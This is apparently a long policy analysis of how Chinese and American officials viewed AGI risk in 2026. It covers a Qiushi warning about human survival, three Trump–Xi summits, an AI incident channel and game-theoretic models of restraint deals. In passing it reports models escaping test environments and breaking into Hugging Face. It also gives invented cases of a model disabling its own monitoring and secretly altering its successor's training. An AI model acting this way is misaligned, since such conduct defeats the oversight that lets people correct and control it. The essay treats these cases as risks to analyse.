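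The stricter reading seems more likely. Qing Yuan had just described agents that evolve by themselves, and the sentence is about what AI might become during the *baofa*, which would be odd if the word meant a commercial boom. The English term was also in the news. Seven weeks earlier, a group of AI pioneers and executives had warned that the world was not ready for an "intelligence explosion" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). The choice of reading affects how much the article shows about how fast its author expected AI to progress, but not the claim about human survival, which no translator disputes.

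After such a diagnosis, the proposed treatment is mild. Qing Yuan recommends:

- faster development and open sharing of tools for detecting deepfakes, tracing software flaws and identifying risks;
- security "red lines" that nobody may cross, together with laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control;
- help for developing countries with computing power and training;
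- long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection;
- cooperation that begins with subjects of "low sensitivity", such as climate warning, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services for the public.

Qing Yuan does not define the red lines or say whether they would forbid a model from, for example, copying itself or helping to build its successor. In the same passage, Qing Yuan asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The article contains no call to slow down.

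The last recommendation reveals the most about what Qing Yuan thinks is achievable. Qing Yuan argues that rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon, so they should do the easy things first and build trust. But sharing flood forecasts would do nothing to stop a model from escaping human constraint. Joint risk assessment would be more useful, but Qing Yuan mentions it only as one of several areas where mistrust between the great powers has made cooperation hard to advance. Someone who thought the danger was serious but some years away might accept this order of work, though someone who thought it immediate probably would not.

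### Who Qing Yuan is

Qing Yuan is probably a pen name. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind it, so the article's official standing is uncertain. The journal prints the name without a job title or institution, whereas Yang is identified at the end of his essay as a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing. *Qiushi* has long published its editors' collective views under another pen name, Qiu Shi, which sounds like the journal's name.

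If the name Qing Yuan stands for the journal's editors or a writing group in the party apparatus, the article represents an institution that answers to the Central Committee. If Qing Yuan is one scholar, the article represents that scholar and whoever approved the text. Either way, it carries much less authority than a speech by Xi. Qing Yuan quotes Xi more than once but does not attribute the warning about human survival to him. jacquesthibs notes that a reader could take the article as the journal's own view without inferring a policy change.

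On November 27, eight days after Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the *Qiushi* website reprinted the first part of the article, including the warning but not the recommendations. The editors had time to reconsider the warning, so somebody at the journal evidently stood by it. Like the repeated questions from Xi's speech, the reprint is not an independent warning. The two website editors credited with it had also handled Zhong Yan's commentary in July, so a small group may account for much of what *Qiushi* has published on the subject.

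According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged this the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That judgment depends on both the wording and the outlet. Xi outranks the journal but has been vaguer. Zeng was more explicit, but was speaking as an individual in an interview. Officials at the internet regulator had already published comparable wording, but in documents that few people outside the field would read.

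### A production tool or another mind

Five months earlier, *Qiushi* had published a very different view in Yang's essay for *Hongqi Wengao*, another of its magazines. Yang writes that AI is neither a mysterious "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He argues that people want to build a technical system that extends human abilities and carries out society's will, not another "mind". He describes modern AI as statistical modeling that compresses huge amounts of data and extracts patterns from it. In Marxist terms, he writes, it is a new tool of production, without consciousness, judgment about values or moral responsibility. He warns that both panic about machines replacing people and the belief that algorithms solve everything could lead to strategic misjudgment.

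Yang directly disagrees with Zeng, who thinks a superintelligence would resemble a living being. He disagrees less directly with Qing Yuan. A system can pursue the wrong goal without having a mind, as Zhong Yan's paperclip example was meant to show, and Yang himself asks for monitoring, risk warnings and an emergency response system to keep AI controllable. But he sees AI's dangers as a problem of managing a technology well, and he doesn't mention models that evolve by themselves or turn against people. He worries mainly that China depends on foreign chips and tends to follow other countries' ideas.

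The editors presented Yang's essay as one of three by invited scholars, "for readers' reference". In the second, Wang Xiaowei argues that nobody should treat AI as an ordinary technical upgrade, because it changes the basic situation of human beings. Party magazines were evidently still open to debate on the question in June. Yang wrote before the OpenAI incident, so the contrast with November could reflect intervening events, or only a different author.

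### How much of the language was new

Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years by the time Qing Yuan's article appeared. AsiaOne traces the idea through a series of documents connected with the Cyberspace Administration:

| Date | Document | What its authors wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI safety governance framework | Nobody can rule out that future AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control |
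| September 2025 | Expanded framework | The same could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| After September 2025 | Expert interpretation on the regulator's website | The principle guards against risks to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose" |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior; "operational loss of control" is a security risk |

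Most of the ideas in the November sentence had therefore appeared before. The expert interpretation included the threat to human survival, and the 2025 framework included something very like an intelligence explosion. The general idea of models that people cannot control was older, and was in the Bletchley Declaration that both governments signed in 2023.

The warning did change in two ways. First, it appeared in a higher-ranking outlet. A technical framework instructs companies and specialists, while party officials across the country read *Qiushi* to learn how the party thinks, so a phrase that moves from one to the other reaches people who decide budgets and careers. Second, it moved from the future to the present. The 2024 framework described a future possibility that nobody could rule out, but in November 2026 Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of it. That summer's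 incidents had supplied some evidence for this claim.

Of these documents, only the May guidelines include a clear request for companies to do something about a present-day product, which makes them better evidence than the warnings. AsiaOne reports that they also leave the final say over an agent's decisions with its user. Still, "operational loss of control" could easily mean an agent that deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong supplier. The Chinese rules let developers hire outside assessors but do not place independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic had suggested. Following the rules costs companies some money, but much less than holding back a finished model would.

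### Belief, criticism or leadership

The new language could mean that Chinese leaders had become more afraid of AI. Two things support this reading: the tone hardened after two incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and officials kept referring to early warning and emergency response, as they had since the Politburo session of April 2025. But Chen left the danger out, Yang played it down, and the government did nothing that only a frightened government would do. If leaders who had grown more afraid were twice as likely to let *Qiushi* print such a sentence as leaders who had not, an analyst who began with a 30% probability that they had grown more afraid would move to about 46%. The sentence deserves attention, but that analyst should still be slightly doubtful.

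These warnings are partly criticism of the United States. Zhong Yan blamed American policy for the OpenAI incident. Chen named two American models and complained about export controls. Qing Yuan accused "individual countries" of stretching the idea of national security, splitting the global supply chain and forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. Because the most capable models are American, a warning about "frontier models" can also be a warning about American ones.

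This explanation fits Zhong Yan's commentary better than it fits the November article. Qing Yuan names no American company or model, and presents loss of control as a shared problem that no single country can manage, without blaming any one country. The article also appeared in Chinese, in a journal for party members. A writer who wanted to shame Washington would have chosen a different audience, and would hardly have needed to raise human extinction when they could have cited export controls and the Hugging Face break-in.

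The third possibility is that China wants to lead the global governance of AI and needs a danger large enough to justify global rules. Most of the November article supports this. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that give a few developed countries 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and argues that poorer countries therefore have little say in the rules. Qing Yuan proposes remedies through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. Zhong Yan similarly pointed out that the UN secretary-general had endorsed Xi's proposals. The date also matters because the article appeared three days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen, when foreigners were likely to read a Chinese text about shared dangers and modest first steps.

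A bid for leadership explains the article as a whole, but it did not require the sentence about survival. China had campaigned for years for a larger role in AI governance by talking about fairness and access, which most developing countries want to hear about. Extinction is a riskier theme for that audience because it lends support to the Americans who want to slow AI down, whom Beijing had spent September rejecting. An author with only diplomatic aims had good reason to leave the sentence out. Qing Yuan included it and the editors reprinted it, which suggests that some people with influence over the party's theoretical work take the danger itself seriously. Neither version of the article shows whether they include anyone on the Politburo.

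## The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Three days after *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed, and the accounts differ on several points relevant to what either side expects from AI. Both include a government dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, though they use different names for the technology. Most of the other points appear in only one account.

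| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Channel for incidents | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout the list of outcomes |
| Human control | Treasury Secretary Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi wants AI always to be under human control |
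| Military decisions | Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | Absent from the readout of the Shenzhen meeting |

### Beijing, May 13 to 15

Trump's trip was the first by an American president to China in nine years. The White House headlined its summary with deals for workers, farmers and industry, and listed first an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The agreement on AI is clearest in a Chinese source. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that the two leaders held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments.

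The same introduction calls this a resumption because American and Chinese officials had already met once, in Geneva in 2024. Trump had therefore agreed to restart a Biden-era dialogue, which is a modest step. It reveals little about AGI, since the Geneva talks, according to the same collection, had covered AI's risks in general, global governance and other shared concerns. Fudan University (2026) judged that the Beijing meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries, and thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

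The Tsinghua essays are more useful as evidence of what Chinese specialists wanted from such a dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote just before Trump's visit that AI-assisted cyberattacks and the misuse of AI in biology deserved particular attention. Xiao suggested that the two countries strengthen communication about major AI incidents, discuss how to test models, and build confidence over military AI. By late November, American officials had announced something close to each of these proposals.

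Xiao's center had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so its ideas could have reached both governments. But those ideas are also obvious first steps for two rivals, so officials may have arrived at them independently.

Xiao's argument for better communication applies even without AGI. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, a government may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's agents broke out of a test and shut down part of a Chinese power grid. Officials in Beijing might reasonably suspect the American military. An immediate warning from Washington, with some technical details, could prevent retaliation. The agents in this example would not have to be more capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July.

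The essays do mention loss of control, both as a subject of the unofficial talks and as one of several technical risks that Sun Chenghao, another fellow at the center, thinks both countries share. Sun lists it beside the tendency of language models to make things up. Lu Chuanying devotes a separate essay to AGI, calling it an issue of "paramount strategic importance" but saying that when it will arrive is unpredictable. These scholars take AGI seriously, but Xiao and Sun built their case for cooperation mostly on dangers that existing models pose.

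### Washington, September 23 to 25

Economic officials prepared for the summit. On September 20 Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned AI in its headline but gave it only one sentence in the text, after the discussion of trade. The Americans proposed their alert system at these talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, and that the summit then ended without a formal AI agreement.

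Bessent and He ran the most active channel between the two countries, and a government with an urgent worry about AI might well use whatever channel was working. The choice of negotiators therefore does not show that both governments saw AI as a commercial matter.

The leaders spoke about AI in public on September 24. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Earlier that day Trump had written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. It called the exchange the first time the two men had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

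Two days later Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed the results. The seventh item establishes the AI dialogue, schedules the next exchange for November and provides for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's text, as Stan quotes it, has the same substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. It found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

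The dialogue and the channel are thus the only AI measures from September that both governments confirmed in writing. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list includes no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

The omission looks deliberate, because the Chinese drafters quoted joint language elsewhere. The first item on their list quotes the phrase "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity" to describe the whole relationship. They could have quoted "super intelligence" in the same way if Xi had accepted it as a joint term. The foreign ministry said at the time that China respected the American wording, which a government would more naturally say about another government's term than about one it had adopted.

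Chinese official texts do contain the term "super intelligence", but as an American expression. The readout from Shenzhen in November uses it once, to summarize what Trump said, and uses "artificial intelligence" for what Xi said.

This disagreement over a name has almost no bearing on AGI, because the American term also covers ordinary AI. For example, officials could spend an entire session of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on forged videos.

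China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the purpose more narrowly. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says the leaders agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Misuse is something people do with AI, so Wang's summary leaves out the danger of a model that acts against everyone's wishes, which Xi's phrase about human control can cover. The minister of state security had also left out this danger in his essay two weeks earlier.

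### Dialogue without global governance

As soon as the visit ended, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence as long as it did not drift toward global governance. According to Stan, the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Beijing described the dialogue differently. On September 28 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that China wanted a fair global system for governing AI, with the United Nations at its center. Xinhua's Japanese service reports that Guo then presented the talks with Washington as an important way of helping AI develop for everyone's benefit. Guo thus linked the talks to global governance, while Kratsios accepted them on condition that they did not lead to it.

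Each government held its position before the dialogue, so neither statement shows much about how dangerous that government thought AI was. The statements do show that the two governments had agreed to meet but not on the purpose of the meeting.

### Did the November session take place?

Public statements do not show whether the dialogue met. The White House said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first session would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a financial news site. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described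 the session as forthcoming. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen two days later does not mention a session, and there is no public list of participants.

China's Commerce Ministry announced on November 19 that the Board of Trade, a body for negotiating tariff cuts that also grew out of the May summit, had held its first meeting, by video, on November 13. The lack of a similar announcement about AI is therefore slight evidence that the AI session had not happened by then.

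The two governments could also keep to the wording of their promise without involving any specialist on AI safety. Both referred to a "next exchange", which suggests that they counted the talks in New York as an earlier one. They could use the term just as loosely again and count a conversation between Trump and Xi, or between Bessent and He, as the exchange due in November.

Six months after the leaders agreed in Beijing to talk about AI, it was still unclear whether a dedicated session had taken place. Leaders who expected to lose control of AI within a year or two would presumably have moved faster. But the Board of Trade took just as long to hold its first meeting, even though both leaders cared about trade, so the delay may reflect only slow bureaucracy in both countries.

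### Shenzhen, November 19

In a speech on November 10, Bessent described what he hoped the third meeting would do for the dialogue (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and he wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

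Bessent's last phrase is close to what Xi had said at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting guardrails. This was the closest the two governments came in 2026 to describing the danger in the same terms. Bessent is a senior official and was reading from a prepared text, so the wording was probably deliberate. But he was about to leave for China with a trade agenda, so he had an obvious reason to sound agreeable.

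The leaders met for about an hour during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes an unusually warm occasion. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reprints Xinhua's readout, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump calls for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

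Xi had used nearly the same words about human control in July and September, so repeating them adds little new evidence. Still, a readout of an hour-long meeting has room for very few sentences on AI, and Xi's staff used theirs on human control. Trump listed AI among things to trade and develop together. Euronews reported that he rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

#### "Minimum guardrails"

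The strongest description of the result came from the press. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to the article, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but they did not discuss what it meant.

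BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its phrase about minimum guardrails needs support from an official text. The Chinese readout doesn't mention guardrails, and Trump spent part of the day arguing against regulation. He may have used that phrase, or a similar one, to describe the dialogue and the incident channel that already existed. Unless a source lists the guardrails, they cannot count as something the two governments agreed on.

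#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent announced a more specific result on the American television channel CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
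- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version is far broader than the others. It would apply to a drone that picks its own target during a battle, which the third version would permit as long as a person had ordered the battle. None of the three defines "involved", a word that covers both an officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who has ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

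The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, and Beijing may have chosen not to publish the point. But when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, Chinese scholars treated the statement as an important consensus. Sun, writing in the Tsinghua collection, called it a clear red line and hoped that the two countries would extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun thought the definition and scope would need more discussion, perhaps starting among scholars, and warned against rushing into substantive military talks. If Bessent is right, the leaders went well beyond that in one conversation. More likely, they agreed on a principle and left the definitions for later.

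Even a precise rule of this kind would, like the nuclear statement, be weak evidence about AGI.

### The chip controls

On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had let these companies avoid the export rules, because they could train models on the chips without importing them. Bessent said afterward that this remote access "has been curtailed", and that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a license.

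Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales was good evidence that his administration did not expect superintelligence to be both imminent and decisive. The November controls weaken that conclusion slightly, since closing the rental route costs American companies and their partners some business. They don't reverse it, because H200 sales were still legal. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips because it was trying to build its own, and guessed that it was "probably many years behind".

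Domestic politics also offers an explanation unrelated to AGI. Ng reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Any administration would have found it hard to look relaxed about selling chips to China that week.

The controls are nevertheless the only measure connected with the meetings that restricts how capable a model can become, and one government imposed them on the other. No limit on a model's abilities, the computing power used to train it or the speed of development appears in the Chinese list of September outcomes, the White House's terms for the dialogue and the channel, the readout from Shenzhen or Bessent's account of the military understanding.

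### What counts as an incident

Two governments would want a way to warn each other if they both feared losing control of superintelligence, worried about hackers, or worried about mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel's existence therefore does little to show which of these concerns led to it. Their definition of an incident would show this, but neither government has published one. EconoTimes adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

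Four invented events show how much depends on the definition:

| Event | Reportable if the worry is cyberattacks | Reportable if the worry is loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a Chinese model to break into American hospitals | Yes | No |
| An American model escapes from a test and attacks a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| A model switches off its own monitoring inside a laboratory, and nobody outside is harmed | No | Yes |
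| A model secretly changes the training of its successor, and engineers catch it | No | Yes |

The last two rows are the most informative. A government that reported such an event would reveal to its main rival that one of its laboratories had a serious problem, and probably something about how advanced the laboratory's models were. It would gain no protection against hackers. Officials would accept this only if they thought an out-of-control model in one country could endanger both.

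Some invented figures illustrate the difference. An analyst starts with a 30% probability that both leaders fear losing control of AI. If leaders with that fear would set up a channel 90% of the time, and leaders who worry only about hacking and accidents would do so 70% of the time, news of the channel raises the estimate to about 36%. If the first group would set up a channel covering events inside laboratories 40% of the time, and the second group 5% of the time, news of that channel would raise the estimate from 30% to about 77%.

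Officials' statements so far support both interpretations. Bessent wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. That sounds more like reporting accidents than chasing criminals, and a broad reading could include accidents inside a laboratory. But the original American proposal was for incidents that threaten national security, and Wang Yi spoke of misuse. Returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. So far, American officials have expressed fear of what China might do with AI more plainly than any fear of AI itself.

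## What shared expectations would do to a restraint agreement

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to report incidents to each other, but not to limit how capable a model may become. Whether converging expectations would make such a limit more likely depends on whether the governments come to agree about AGI's timing, its decisiveness or its dangers.

One argument is that convergence removes an opportunity for a deal. A government that considers AGI a distant prospect loses little by promising not to build it, so its rival should get the promise before that government changes its mind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke came close to this view in The Wire China, writing that there was far more scope for cooperation than Americans supposed because China was not racing. They also thought talk of a winner-takes-all race was damaging the prospects for cooperation.

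The opposing argument is that real limits would cost a country's companies sales and let foreign inspectors near its laboratories, so only a government that takes AGI seriously will accept them. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) formalize this argument mathematically in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and conclude that American and Chinese incentives would favor cooperation if both governments thought the risk of catastrophe outweighed the advantage of being first.

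### A worked example

Two invented states, Northland and Southland, each decide whether to push ahead toward AGI or hold back. They choose once, at the same time. The example measures every outcome against the one in which both hold back, which counts as 0. It uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that AGI is within reach.
- B is what a state gains by leading, and what the other loses by falling behind. It equals 10.
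- D is what each state loses in a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI. It equals 100.
- q is the chance of catastrophe if AGI is within reach and one state pushes ahead.
- r is the same chance if both push ahead. It is higher than q because rivals cut corners.

A state that pushes ahead alone gets p(B − qD). A state that holds back alone gets p(−B − qD), because its rival gains the lead and a catastrophe would hurt both. If both push ahead, neither gains a lead and each gets −prD.

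| What a state gets | q = 0.05, r = 0.10 | q = 0.15, r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It pushes ahead alone | +5p | −5p |
| It holds back alone | −15p | −25p |
| Both push ahead | −10p | −20p |

With the lower chances of catastrophe, Northland and Southland face a prisoner's dilemma. If Southland holds back, Northland gains 5p by pushing ahead. If Southland pushes ahead, Northland loses 10p by pushing too and 15p by holding back. Northland does better by pushing in either case, and the same is true for Southland. So both push and each loses 10p, when they could have had 0 by both holding back.

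With the higher chances, a state that pushes ahead alone loses 5p, so each state holds back if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to push ahead, it still does better by pushing ahead too. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both states want the deal, and each will keep it if it is confident enough that the other will.

A deal requires less trust when both sides are more afraid. With q at 0.15, Northland should hold back if it thinks Southland is more than 50% likely to do the same. If q rises to 0.25 and r to 0.30, a probability above 25% is enough.

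A government will be tempted to push ahead alone unless qD exceeds B, which here means a q above 10%. If two governments both raised their estimate of q from 2% to 8%, they would agree that the danger is greater, but each would still want to break a deal.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar threshold for when restraint by both countries is stable. Suppose that accelerating would raise a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that first place is worth 8 more than second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Restraint by both is stable if the shared harm from riskier development is above 1.6, but if it is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise concludes that adding cumulative dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

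### When AGI seems closer

A change in how soon governments expect AGI works mainly through p. Since p multiplies every payoff, it raises the stakes without changing which choice is best. The following figures are for the prisoner's dilemma:

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from breaking a deal while the other keeps it | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Worth of the deal to each state, compared with a race | 0.5 | 5 |
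| Worth of the deal after each pays 1 for verification | −0.5 | 4 |

At a p of 0.05, neither state would accept a verification burden of 1 for a deal worth 0.5. At a p of 0.5, the deal is well worth verifying, as people who want governments to take AGI seriously would predict, but the temptation to cheat is also ten times as great.

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) helps explain this mixed result. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they have little to gain by exploiting each other and little to lose by being exploited, when mutual cooperation brings large gains and its failure large losses, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Under these conditions, a higher p favors cooperation by making it more valuable as AGI comes to seem closer,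 but also discourages it by raising the gain from exploiting a partner and the loss from being exploited.

Much depends on how cheating is punished. Sanctions that impose a fixed loss of 1 would deter cheating when p is 0.05 and cheating gains 0.25, but not when p is 0.5 and it gains 2.5. If the deal instead collapses and both states race, the penalty grows along with the gain from cheating. A state then does better to keep the deal whenever the chance of catching it exceeds one in three, whatever the value of p. This holds only if the other state discovers the cheating early enough to catch up.

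Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which states can change course and earn ordinary returns from AI in each round until AGI arrives. They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because those returns then count for more. Their condition for a country that commits to one strategy until AGI arrives has a different implication. If both countries already think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, an earlier AGI makes restraint more attractive. News that AGI is near could thus make a deal more likely between some governments and less likely between others.

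#### Buying a promise from a skeptic

Suppose Northland puts p at 0.5, Southland puts it at 0.05, and both accept the lower chances of catastrophe. Southland would give up only 0.25 by keeping its promise. Northland values the deal at 5, so it could pay both states' verification costs, compensate Southland and still come out 2.75 ahead. If Southland came to share Northland's view of p, it would give up 2.5 by keeping its promise, so in this case convergence does make a deal more expensive.

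However, Southland may want frontier models for reasons unrelated to AGI. If the limits reduce its payoff by 1 through lost sales and slower industrial growth, it will no longer want a deal worth 0.5. The skeptic gives up little by promising restraint only if the limits spare the kinds of AI it wants. China's AI Plus targets for 2027 and 2030 mostly concern the spread of devices and agents, so Beijing might in principle meet them under a cap on the largest training runs. But Chinese officials would also have to believe that the cap was not a way to preserve an American lead.

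Southland might also change its mind after signing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on the same outcome in advance. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which states cannot reach a deal they would both prefer because at least one would later have reason to break it. Northland can foresee that Southland's temptation to break the agreement may grow tenfold, so it would want inspections as strict as those it would demand of a believer. That would remove much of the benefit of dealing with a skeptic.

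#### Does certainty encourage racing?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence in the feasibility of superintelligence encourages racing, which would make it bad news if Beijing became more confident. In the paper's model, each of two states either pauses or races, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Pausing becomes rational once catastrophe seems bad enough compared with winning. For two evenly matched states competing for a winner-takes-all prize, the paper's formulas imply that catastrophe must seem about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers that figure to about 0.8.

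That conclusion goes further than the model supports, because one of the two states always wins in it. The uncertainty only affects how reliably the better-placed state wins, so it represents doubt about who will win more than doubt about whether anyone can. The result is still useful, because two governments that cannot tell who would win have more reason to pause, but it doesn't show that a government should stay skeptical about AGI.

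### When only one state is afraid

Now suppose only Northland believes the higher chances of catastrophe. Southland expects to gain by pushing, whatever Northland does. Northland knows this, and by its own estimates it loses 25p if it holds back and 20p if it pushes, so it pushes too, and the two states race just as they would if neither were afraid.

Northland's fear makes it willing to offer concessions for a deal. At a p of 0.5, it values a deal at 10. Southland values the deal at 5 and would gain 2.5 by breaking it. If Northland offers trade concessions worth 3, spread over time and conditional on Southland's restraint, both states do better by keeping the deal. A frightened government can therefore sometimes secure restraint from a less frightened one by offering concessions.

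Northland first has to show that its fear is real. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Northland would benefit from a slowdown in Southland whether or not it was afraid, so Southland has reason to discount its warnings. Beijing reacted in much this way in September 2026, when it dismissed American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

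Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to illustrate the problem. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain its plan of attack without spoiling it. An AI company has a similar difficulty, because the most convincing evidence that its models are dangerous may also reveal how it built them.

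Fearon is more optimistic about a pure stag hunt. He thinks it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. This supports the case for a US–China dialogue, but only if each government knows that the other fears catastrophe enough to make the situation a stag hunt. If Northland misjudges Southland's view of the danger, it may hold back and then find that Southland always intended to push.

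The evidence that fear is growing on both sides is uneven. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and new government institutes for AI safety. Apart from the declaration, which China signed, these mostly show Western opinion. Trump also revoked Biden's order in 2025. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026 would support their argument better, although its standing is uncertain.

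### If the winner takes everything

In the example, a stronger belief that AGI would be decisive means a higher B. Doubling B to 20 in the assurance game makes pushing ahead alone worth +5p again, which returns the states to a prisoner's dilemma. A Chinese leadership that came to share both the fear of losing control and the belief in a decisive lead might therefore be no easier to bargain with than before.

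Lowering B has the opposite effect. If B is 4 in the original prisoner's dilemma, a state that pushes alone loses p. A state that holds back while the other pushes loses 9p, less than the 10p that each loses in a race. Both states then hold back without any agreement. Officials who doubt that a lead in AI would last, as David Sacks did in 2025, help restraint in this respect. But Sacks also dismissed the danger, and a state that sees no danger has no reason to hold back.

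The best-known model of such a race is "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Competing teams choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Teams take fewer precautions when they are more hostile to one another, and may also take fewer when they know more about each other's progress. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong incentive to take fewer precautions, but it may be more careful if it is unsure of its position.

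The outcome also depends on how bad the teams believe disaster would be. In the 2016 model, disaster is worse for a team than a rival's victory, except at maximum hostility, when the two are equally bad. Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be much worse even then, which adds two possible outcomes. One is the assurance game. In the other, which they call "Subversion", the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races. Chinese companies are some months behind the American frontier, so American opponents of a one-sided pause have reason to worry about this outcome.

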